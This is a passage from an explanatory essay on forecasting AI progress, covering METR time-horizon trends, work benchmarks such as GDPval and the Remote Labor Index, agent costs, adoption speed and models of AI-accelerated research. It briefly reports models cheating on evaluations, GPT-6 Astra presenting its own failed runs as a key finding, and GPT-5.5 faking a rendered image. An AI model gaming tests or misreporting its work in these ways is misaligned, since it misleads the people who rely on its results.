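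METR's author replies that the tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so errors in individual times hardly affect the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in the human times in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons themselves changed more. For instance, counting failed human attempts, which METR ignores, raised them by 28–47%.

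METR's reply is stronger for the long trend than for the recent one. If experts have overestimated how long the longest tasks take by a factor of two, today's best horizon would be 13.5 hours. The average doubling time since GPT-2 would rise only from 6.0 months to 6.4, but the doubling time since early 2025 would rise from 4.2 months to 5.3. METR's Tom Cunningham has raised the same concern about the acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler couldn't test a related possibility, that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people.

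**The people METR timed were new to the work.** Someone who already knows a codebase is much faster. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own programming jobs, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At that ratio, a 27-hour task for a newcomer might take an experienced insider 1.5 to 5.4 hours. METR accepts this and recommends thinking of its tasks as work for a new hire or a freelancer. The gap between newcomers and insiders doesn't change the doubling time if the ratio is the same for short and long tasks.

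**The error bars are wide**, and METR's author says people should take them seriously. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a range from under 2 hours to over 20, and the author had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. Longer tasks have since narrowed the range, but a new model that scores 20% higher than the last one may still not be better. The trend is more reliable than any single point because it covers more than four orders of magnitude.

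**A model that fails half the time isn't much use.** METR notes that the 80% trend is about as steep as the 50% trend, and expects the same at higher success rates. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because METR calculates both horizons from the same two fitted numbers for each model. In the variant that Fithian used as a baseline, every model has the same β, so the 80% horizon is by definition a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon.

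Some jobs need a success rate of 98% or more. Two simple models suggest how much shorter the horizon would be at 99% than at 50%. Ord treats a long task as a chain of steps, each with the same small risk of failure, so the chance of success halves each time the task lengthens by one 50% horizon. A 27-hour horizon at 50% then becomes 23 minutes at 99%. If the odds of success are instead inversely proportional to the task's length, the 99% horizon is 16 minutes.

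*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared similar curves on a set of mathematical programming puzzles and found that they ranked models in nearly the same order. But nobody has checked either curve at 99%. METR's author estimates that doing so would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

**Companies train models on tasks like these.** A program that can score a benchmark task can also score practice tasks for reinforcement learning. To avoid overestimating real ability, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than those AI companies train on, which a METR author concedes is hard. Models also cheat, which is why METR couldn't produce a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

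The gains may be partly specific to this kind of training. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on that setup. But the benchmark has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch could have missed a real acceleration.

Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. This suggests that messiness delays progress more than it blocks it, at least within METR's task set. Work inside companies is messier still, and Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons there are dozens of times shorter than the trend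 implies.

The last of these objections weakens the forecast most, because training aimed at checkable tasks could make the trend steeper than progress in general. Most of the other objections only change the trend's level or add a delay.

### Exponential, faster or S-shaped?

METR's trend is exponential. On data up to March 2025, it fitted much better than a linear trend and better than a hyperbola, a curve that speeds up until it reaches infinity on a particular date.

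*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted S-shaped curves to METR's original data and concluded that a plateau was plausible. METR objects that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

The data rule out a plateau just above today's level but not one at six months of work. On a standard S-curve, the growth rate is the early rate multiplied by (1 − H/K), where H is the current horizon and K is the ceiling. If the ceiling is 1,000 hours, about half a working year, growth at 27 hours is still 97% of the early rate. METR couldn't have detected that 3% slowdown, because its range for the doubling time since 2023 was 107 to 161 days. A ceiling of 40 hours would have cut growth by two-thirds, which METR would have noticed.

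There is also an argument for faster-than-exponential growth. People can keep working on a project for as long as it takes, so an AI that matched them at everything would have an infinite measured horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so the doubling time would have to shrink at some point.

Suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 3.6 months. AI reaches a working year in 17 months instead of 22, and the horizon becomes infinite after:

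3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months

The rate of shrinkage is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. METR's author notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing this one assumption can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

The record fits one or two jumps to a faster exponential better than a doubling time that keeps shrinking. In January 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, and the November estimate was about 110 days. The task sets differ, so the increase doesn't prove that progress slowed, but steady acceleration should have produced a shorter time. For the next year, an exponential with a doubling time of about four months is a reasonable forecast. After that the three curves diverge quickly, and the data give little reason to prefer one.

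### The same progress on different scales

Whether growth looks exponential at all depends on the scale. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains this with chess. Players have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts who will win. A 400-point gap means odds of about ten to one. If a chess program gains 50 points a year, its rating rises in a straight line, while its odds of beating a fixed opponent multiply by:

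10^(50 / 400) = 1.33

The odds of winning therefore grow exponentially, by 33% a year. Linear growth in Elo and exponential growth in the odds predict the same results. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) made this point by inventing "ExpElo", a rating that grows exponentially whenever Elo grows linearly. Ord considers the odds more natural, because Elo takes their logarithm and then adds several arbitrary constants.

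Time horizons work in much the same way. In Hilton's model, an AI's odds of success equal its horizon divided by the task's length. The fitted curves for models from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet come fairly close to this rule. Applied to an eight-hour task, it gives:

| Time horizon | Odds of success | log₂ of the odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 to 8 | −3 | 11% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | −1 | 33% |
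| 16 hours | 2 to 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 64 hours | 8 to 1 | 3 | 89% |
| 256 hours | 32 to 1 | 5 | 97% |

The first column grows exponentially, the third rises in a straight line, and the last traces an S-curve. All three describe the same models.

The ECI is a scale like the third column, which is why its chart is close to straight while the time-horizon chart curves sharply upward. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that the two charts are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. Lewis points out that if hours of human work were the true measure of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything that came before it. Similarly, Fithian found in METR's data that an abstract ability score with no reference to hours, once rescaled, almost exactly reproduced METR's published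 chart.

The choice of scale doesn't change a forecast's date. If a straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve in time horizons describe the same trend, they reach any given level of performance on the same day. The scale does change the apparent shape of progress, so someone who sees steady, modest gains on the ECI has no better evidence than someone who sees an explosion in time horizons.

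Sudden changes are an exception, because smoothly stretching an axis can bend a straight line but can't create or remove a sharp corner. If progress abruptly sped up in 2024, the break should appear on any sensible scale. Both the ECI and time horizons show faster growth from around then. A gradual acceleration is much harder to establish, because a different axis could turn it into a straight line.

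Ord's argument also limits what an infinite time horizon would mean. He compares the horizon to the average time a machine runs before it fails, which becomes infinite when the machine's success rate reaches 100%. An AI with an infinite horizon would therefore be perfectly reliable on the kinds of tasks in METR's set, however long they were. It could still be worse than a person at learning from a few examples or coming up with an idea that no task in the set required.

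## From test results to paid work

The best public models can complete about half of the tasks in METR's newer set that take a skilled person 27 hours. Jobs last for years, and much of what people do in them is very unlike a test task, so a forecast that AI will do most paid cognitive work needs evidence from actual work.

### What a job adds to a task

Benchmark tasks are usually self-contained, with a clear goal and a result that someone can score. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that real tasks often depend on other tasks and other people. Goals can change partway through a project, and sometimes nobody knows yet what needs doing. People may also disagree about whether the finished work is any good.

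Suppose a manager asks for an updated sales report. An employee who has worked there for two years knows that the director reads only the first page and that one region always sends its January figures late. Nobody has written this down. An agent that gets only the request and a spreadsheet may produce an accurate report that the manager can't use.

Feedback is also slower. A programmer can test code in seconds, but a company may need a year to find out that it entered the wrong market. Slow feedback makes mistakes harder to correct and gives AI developers less to train on, because reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts.

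Employees also learn on the job. Someone who makes a mistake in March will usually avoid it in June, whereas an agent has to find its note about the mistake and recognize that it applies.

AI companies are working on some of these problems. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, earlier models sometimes treated a mid-task correction as a new goal and forgot the original request. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, handles such corrections better. It also asks questions when the answer could change the result, and while it waits, it keeps working on the parts that don't depend on the reply.

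An AI that could do everything on a computer still couldn't do all the work in most jobs. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer, and he calls Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI. But he notes that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many.

### Errors over many steps

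An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes only 37% of 100-step jobs correctly if nobody catches its errors. People also make mistakes often, but they finish long projects because they notice many of their mistakes and go back to fix them.

Suppose the agent checks every step, catches a share c of its errors and redoes the step each time it catches one. The chance that a step ends up right is:

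0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × (1 − c))

The denominator adds up the two ways a step can end, which are that the agent gets it right or that it makes a mistake and misses it. Over 100 steps, this gives:

| Share of errors caught | Chance of finishing 100 steps correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

Catching nine in ten of its errors helps an agent about as much as making a tenth as many. This is one reason agents do so well at programming, where they can run tests after every change.

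An agent can also redo the whole job. If each attempt succeeds 37% of the time, five attempts will produce at least one success 90% of the time. But someone has to recognize the successful attempt, and the failures have to be independent. Retrying would probably not have helped GPT-5 with the METR tasks it failed every time.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has tested whether models can do its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, from October 2026. Six leading models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new hire would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

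Epoch AI then graded the results by the standards it sets for employees. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong, Burnham and Bye still consider this a failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back each of these pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The score also doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to automating the tasks, since the models may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones.

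In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. A person might make that mistake too, but GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, which would have misled anyone who trusted its report.

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models, and again none of the six met its standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a serious weakness in an agent that has to catch its own errors.

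GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models with similar overall capability scores can therefore differ greatly in how well they do a particular employer's work.

This is a small test at one organization, and a less demanding employer might accept more. It is also harsher than a real first week, because a new hire can revise a draft after getting comments. But Epoch AI regularly pays people to do these tasks, and it applied its usual standards.

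AI has also improved on the test. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI tried to automate his own tasks, and AI failed all of them. By October, Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch AI removed that task from the test and now partly automates that work.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two larger tests compare AI with professionals in many occupations. OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks, which take people about seven hours on average. Other experts compare a model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie.

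Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied on nearly half the tasks in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory*. GPT-5.5 raised the score to 84.9% in April 2026, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports.

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses GDPval's tasks to rank newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with an Elo rating of 1866, but its lead over the next two models is within the margin of error. The ranking includes no human work, so it can't show how much further AI has moved ahead of the professionals.

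A score of 84.9% does not mean that AI can do 84.9% of these jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the model receives all the information it needs and submits its work once. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote for a possible customer from a spreadsheet of prices. A real account manager might also have to find the customer, work out what they need and negotiate when they object to the price.

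Brand and Burnham also looked at APEX-Agents, a benchmark of tasks in banking, consulting and law. The model has to find what it needs among duplicate files, half-finished projects and material about other clients. Experts need only about two hours per task, but the best model scored 30% in February 2026, when the top score on GDPval was 74%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because APEX-Agents tasks were deliberately made hard for models. Still, the gap suggests that task length alone isn't enough to predict whether AI can do office work.

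Scores are much lower on the Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety created with the data company Scale AI. The index contains 240 projects, representing more than 6,000 hours of work in 23 kinds of freelancing, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Freelancers had already completed each project for a paying client. Human evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's version to be at least as good.

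The best agent automated 2.5% of the projects when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer results of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026) dates the increase to July 2026 and gives the top score as 16.1%.

GPT-5.5 therefore matched or beat professionals on 84.9% of GDPval tasks and 6.3% of the freelance projects. The tests cover different work. GDPval is mostly research and writing, which suit language models. The freelance projects include building a 3D model of a pair of earbuds with five animations, and arranging "Singing in the Rain" for specific instruments. Brand and Burnham explain that the index favors work evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so it includes a lot of multimedia work, where models are weaker. Neither test is a representative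 sample of paid work.

The freelance index also gives little support to forecasts that rely on time horizons, because a model's success rate does not fall on projects that take people longer. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. For work this varied, an employer could not use a doubling of the time horizon to predict which projects AI could take over next.

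AI is not yet good at checking this work either. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%, so at least 64% of the judge's acceptances were wrong. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a polished picture of a bathroom. To notice the fake, a judge would have to open the 3D model and see that it was crude.

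A separate critic agent still helps improve drafts, even if it is too unreliable to approve the final version. It reviews each project as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises its work until the critic finds no more problems or the money runs out. The Center for AI Safety found that this improved the results.

The automation rate is rising quickly. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the odds of success rose from about 0.026 to 0.19, doubling every 3.1 months. At that rate, the best model would reach a 50% automation rate in early 2027 and 90% around the end of that year. But this projection rests on only two data points, and the models are probably improving more slowly than it implies, because some of the rise came from better testing conditions. Early agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software, while newer ones had up to 24 hours and more than 30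 professional applications.

### METR's developer studies

An early experiment found that AI's test scores did not translate into useful work in software, the field where they should do so most easily. In 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers who maintained large open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

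Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%. It increased their time by 19%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Afterward, they still thought AI had made them 20% faster.

These developers had worked on their projects for about five years on average, so they already knew where to make most changes. The models lacked much of this unwritten knowledge, and the developers spent time reading and correcting code they could have written themselves. The study was good evidence about experts using early-2025 tools on familiar code, but not about beginners or new projects.

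The first trial's result no longer describes current tools. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models speed developers up materially. In the follow-up study, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4% less. Both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect, but METR thinks the true speedup was larger, because some developers refused to do the tasks best suited to AI without it.

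For example, suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for five of them and make no difference to the rest. AI would cut the total from 10 hours to 7.5. But if the developer keeps those five tasks out of the study to be sure of being able to use AI on them, the study will show no speedup.

Developers now also run several agents at once. Each task may take longer even though the developer gets more done in a day, so timing individual tasks mismeasures productivity. METR considers the old design unreliable and is trying other methods, including automated analysis of what coding agents did.

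Code written faster isn't always usable. In another METR study, project maintainers reviewed AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests, and would have rejected about half of them. AI companies now report results on benchmarks that try to measure whether maintainers would accept a model's code. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% on the main part of one such benchmark, FrontierCode 1.1.

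The developers' mistake about their own speed still matters because many estimates of AI's effect on productivity come from workers' own reports of how much time it saved them. In METR's trial, the developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

### What an agent costs

An agent can be much cheaper than a person on work it does well. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt the gotree toolkit for $251, a job that Epoch AI estimates would take an engineer 2 to 17 weeks. At $50 an hour, which according to Lee is the least METR pays its programmers, the engineer would cost $4,000 to $34,000, or 16 to 135 times as much as the agent.

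OpenAI similarly found that models completed GDPval tasks about 100 times more cheaply than experts. The Decoder notes that this counts only the price of running the model and leaves out human review. If an employer tries AI first and has a person redo the work when it fails, the average cost is:

A + R + (1 − p) × H

A is the price of the AI's attempt, R is the cost of reviewing it, p is the chance that the work is acceptable and H is the cost of having a person do it. A seven-hour task at $50 an hour costs $350, so an attempt 100 times cheaper costs $3.50. Suppose a person needs an hour to review it, and GPT-5.5's 84.9% is the chance that the work is good enough:

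3.50 + 50 + 0.151 × 350 = $106

The employer saves 70%, which makes the work about three times cheaper rather than 100 times cheaper. A free model would lower the cost by only another $3.50. Most of the remaining cost is review and failed attempts, so greater reliability would save far more than cheaper computing.

On freelance work, trying AI first could cost more than hiring someone. Clients paid an average of $600 per project on the Remote Labor Index, and Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150. If it spent the full budget and succeeded 15.8% of the time, the average cost would be:

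150 + 0.842 × 600 = $655

Even without the cost of reviewing its work, Fable 5 would have to succeed on more than 25% of projects to save money at these prices. A client who already knew which projects it could do would pay $150 for those instead of $600. That knowledge is therefore valuable, and companies mostly have to gain it by trying AI on their own work.

The best models are also expensive. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 and took 45 minutes per task on Artificial Analysis's main set of tests. The same money would pay a programmer for 32 minutes at $50 an hour. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that many tasks can't justify the price. Employers therefore don't always use the model with the best score.

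But high prices don't last long. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released the same month, beat Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost. If that ratio held on the same tests, each task would cost about $1.33. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes research finding that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

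### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that even very capable AI will change the economy slowly. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" compares it to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything.

They divide the process into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organizations then change how they work. Progress can be very fast at the first stage, which is mostly what benchmarks measure, and slow at the last.

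Their main historical example is the electric factory. At first, owners replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. That took about 40 years, because owners had to redesign their factories and retrain their workers.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed treatment, which is useless for warning the doctor. Hospitals that have had such an experience will reasonably want long trials before they trust the next system.

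On this view, a sudden jump in capability would not cause an equally sudden jump in output. Companies would still have to find good uses, settle who is responsible for errors, and persuade customers and regulators. Many workers would move from doing tasks to specifying and checking them. Brand and Burnham expect a similar result if models reach top scores on benchmarks like GDPval.

One reply is that AI can help with its own adoption. Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an agent can read a company's documents, learn its software and write the code that connects the two. In Aschenbrenner's extreme version of this idea, the drop-in remote worker, a company that can already take on remote employees would have to change little to take on AI ones. New companies could also be built around AI from the start and take customers from those that were slow to change.

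In a 2025 response to the essay, the AI Futures Project wrote that doctors, lawyers and programmers were already using chatbots for work, often before their employers had decided on a policy. It added that people could start using AI in an afternoon because they already had computers and internet connections, whereas electrification had required new wires and new machines.

The reply is strong if the AI can work like a remote employee. Epoch AI gave its models the accounts and context that a new hire would get, and they still couldn't meet its standards. An agent that needs someone to prepare its instructions and check its output is closer to the central electric motor, because a company gains little until it reorganizes around the agent's weaknesses. The speed of adoption therefore depends partly on capability. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right about AI that needs this much help, but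 their historical examples are less relevant to AI that doesn't.

Some obstacles would remain even then. A capable agent can prepare an application to a regulator, but can't make the regulator approve it sooner. It also can't shorten a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years, or take legal responsibility for a bridge.

### Use, revenue, productivity and jobs

People and companies have started using AI, and paying for it, faster than the comparison with electricity would suggest. Near-daily use has more than doubled, according to the Epoch AI research that Stewart describes. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew fivefold in the 16 months to June 2025.

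Productivity data fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view better. In *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage*, Linford (2026) reports on an October 2026 analysis by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. It covered 493 large companies, excluding the seven biggest technology firms, and found that their profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were flat. If AI had already replaced a large share of these companies' workers without reducing sales, revenue per worker should have risen sharply.

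Flat margins alone would be weak evidence, because competition can force companies to pass their savings on to customers. Revenue can also stay flat despite real gains, as when a consulting firm does twice as much work at half the price. But this would have to happen across most of the economy to hide a large effect, and there is little sign that it has.

Smaller gains would be easy to miss. In a US survey from late 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that workers who used generative AI said it saved them 5.4% of their hours. Averaged over all workers, including those who didn't use it, the saving was 1.4%. Even if that figure has since doubled, ordinary changes in the economy could hide it, and some workers may not use the time they save to produce more. METR's trial is also a reason to doubt the workers' own estimates.

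Evidence from 2025 on AI's effect on jobs was mixed. Using US payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar fall. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. The studies can both be right, since a company may stop hiring beginners before it lays anyone off, and a decline among young workers may barely change a national average. Both used data from before the agents of 2026, so they are weak evidence about the effect of those agents.

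The weak productivity data may have an explanation other than slow adoption. Hong and colleagues suggest that work meeting 65% of an employer's criteria still needs a person to find and fix its faults. If so, AI could have little economic effect until it is good enough at a task, and employers would then hand the task over. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, there would be a long delay even after AI was good enough.

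The two explanations make different predictions about tasks that AI can already do well. Epoch AI began using Fable 5.1 for basic charts soon after the model became good enough, which favors the threshold explanation. But Epoch AI is a small group that studies AI for a living, and a bad chart does little harm. A much better test would be how quickly banks and hospitals hand over tasks that AI can do reliably.

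## How AI that does AI research could accelerate progress

AI companies face fewer obstacles to automating their own research than a bank or hospital, which has to satisfy customers and regulators before it hands work over to AI. The companies can give research to their models as soon as the models are good enough, and a model that does useful AI research helps to build a better model. Human researchers produced most of the growth that forecasters extrapolate, so this feedback could change the trend.

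In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Ord quotes Good's conclusion that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

"Unquestionably" was too strong. The argument gives a reason to expect that the machines would keep getting better, but it doesn't establish by how much or how soon. Suppose the first machine builds one that is 10% better, which builds one that is 5% better, and the gains keep halving. Then no machine in the series would be more than about 21% better than the first. Even large gains wouldn't amount to an explosion if each took a decade.

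But the feedback doesn't require a machine as capable as Good's. AI research is one job, and an AI that did it well could start improving its successors while it was still worse than people at law or teaching.

### Fast and slow loops

AI can improve later AI systems through software, chip design or chip production. These feedback loops differ mainly in how long each cycle takes.

The software feedback loop is the fastest because a company can use an improvement almost at once. Ord estimates that a loop in which AI redesigns the supporting software around a model could take seconds, while one in which AI designs a better pre-training process takes months.

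AI can also design better chips for existing factories to make, and Chan and colleagues note that it already helps with chip design. But someone still has to manufacture the chips and install them in data centers before they can run any AI systems that do research.

Improving chip production is slower still. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and Ord expects designing a successor to take decades. Even a major plant upgrade takes two years, long enough for eight three-month training runs.

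The slow loops that produce more chips still matter, because more chips could run more AI researchers and more experiments. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* (2024) points out that the condition for runaway growth is considerably stricter when only software improves than when software and hardware improve together. Most models of an intelligence explosion still hold the stock of chips fixed, because if progress could accelerate under that constraint, it could do so before anyone built a new factory.

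### A model of research

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to explain how research raises productivity in a whole economy. Applied to AI, it is:

rate of software progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency, L is the amount of research labor, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The other two symbols describe the ways research gets less productive.

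λ measures duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, times as fast, because some of them try the same ideas or wait for one another's results.

β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, a team of constant size would improve the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.4, the team's percentage gains shrink by 24% each time efficiency doubles. Something like this has happened in many fields. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development all needed far more researchers to sustain the same rate of progress.

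As long as people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation it depends on the software:

L = C × A

C is the amount of compute available to run AI researchers. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Putting this into the first equation gives:

rate of software progress = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

This is the absolute rate. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is proportional to A^(λ−β) when compute is fixed. So growth speeds up as the software improves if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Economists usually express this as a ratio called the returns to research effort:

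r = λ / β

Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency expands the AI workforce by more than enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and efficiency keeps growing at a constant rate.

Papers on this subject define r differently. Ord uses it for the whole exponent on A, 1 + λ − β, rather than for the ratio λ/β. Under both definitions, growth switches from slowing to accelerating when r passes 1, but the two values usually differ elsewhere. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

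### How large the AI workforce could be

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's workday:

10,000,000,000,000 / 500,000 = 20 million researchers

The estimate allows for a tenfold error either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million. Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models. OpenAI would also have to stop serving customers to use all of this compute for research.

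The AI workforce would also grow quickly without any new chips. The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. If better software explained the whole decline, the number of AI researchers that the same hardware could run would grow 100-fold in eight months to two years. Better chips explain some of it, so growth would be slower than that. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

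The argument so far assumes that progress comes from running more researchers. The relation L = C × A is exact only if A measures how efficiently the software runs. If A measures how efficiently a company can train a model of a given ability, then a higher A means smarter AI researchers, and we must also assume how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth. Ho and Whitfill (2025) observe that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world. Likewise, one brilliant researcher may have an idea that a million mediocre ones would miss. Ord therefore says the standard model describes a "labour explosion". He thinks it gives something like a lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent whenever that was more useful.

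### Two cases

Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.5. When software efficiency doubles, the AI workforce doubles, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^0.6 = 1.52. Ideas also get harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^−0.4 = 0.76. The combined effect is:

1.52 × 0.76 = 1.15

Growth is 15% faster after each doubling, so the next doubling takes 1 / 1.15 = 0.87 times as long as the last.

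Now suppose β is 0.75, so r is 0.8. The larger workforce speeds research up by the same factor of 1.52, but harder ideas multiply the growth rate by 0.59, so the growth rate falls by 10% overall. Progress gradually slows, with each doubling taking 1.11 times as long as the one before.

Both cases in the table start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, roughly the pace implied by the sixfold yearly efficiency gain that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated. The table also shows the case where λ and β are equal.

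| | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 6.8 months |
| Tenth doubling | 1.3 months | 4.5 months | 11.5 months |
| Total time for ten doublings | 26 months | 45 months | 75 months |

Even with r at 0.8, AI doubles the software's efficiency ten times, to about 1,000 times its starting level, in a little over six years on chips the company already has. Software can therefore improve a lot even when r is below 1, which is too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

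The first few doublings also look much the same in all three columns, so an outside observer might need several doublings and accurate measurements to tell which column matches reality.

### Estimating r

No company has fully automated its research, so r has to be estimated from research that people did. When efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is one divided by the other:

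r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

For example, if research effort doubled every year and efficiency tripled, which is 1.58 doublings, r would be 1.58.

The best data come from Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, whose developers work in public. They record how much each change improves the program's Elo rating and how many tests they run on proposed changes. Epoch AI converted the rating gains into the amount of extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and used the number of tests as the measure of research effort. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. The estimate is only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1, so Epoch AI regards it as weak evidence against runaway growth.

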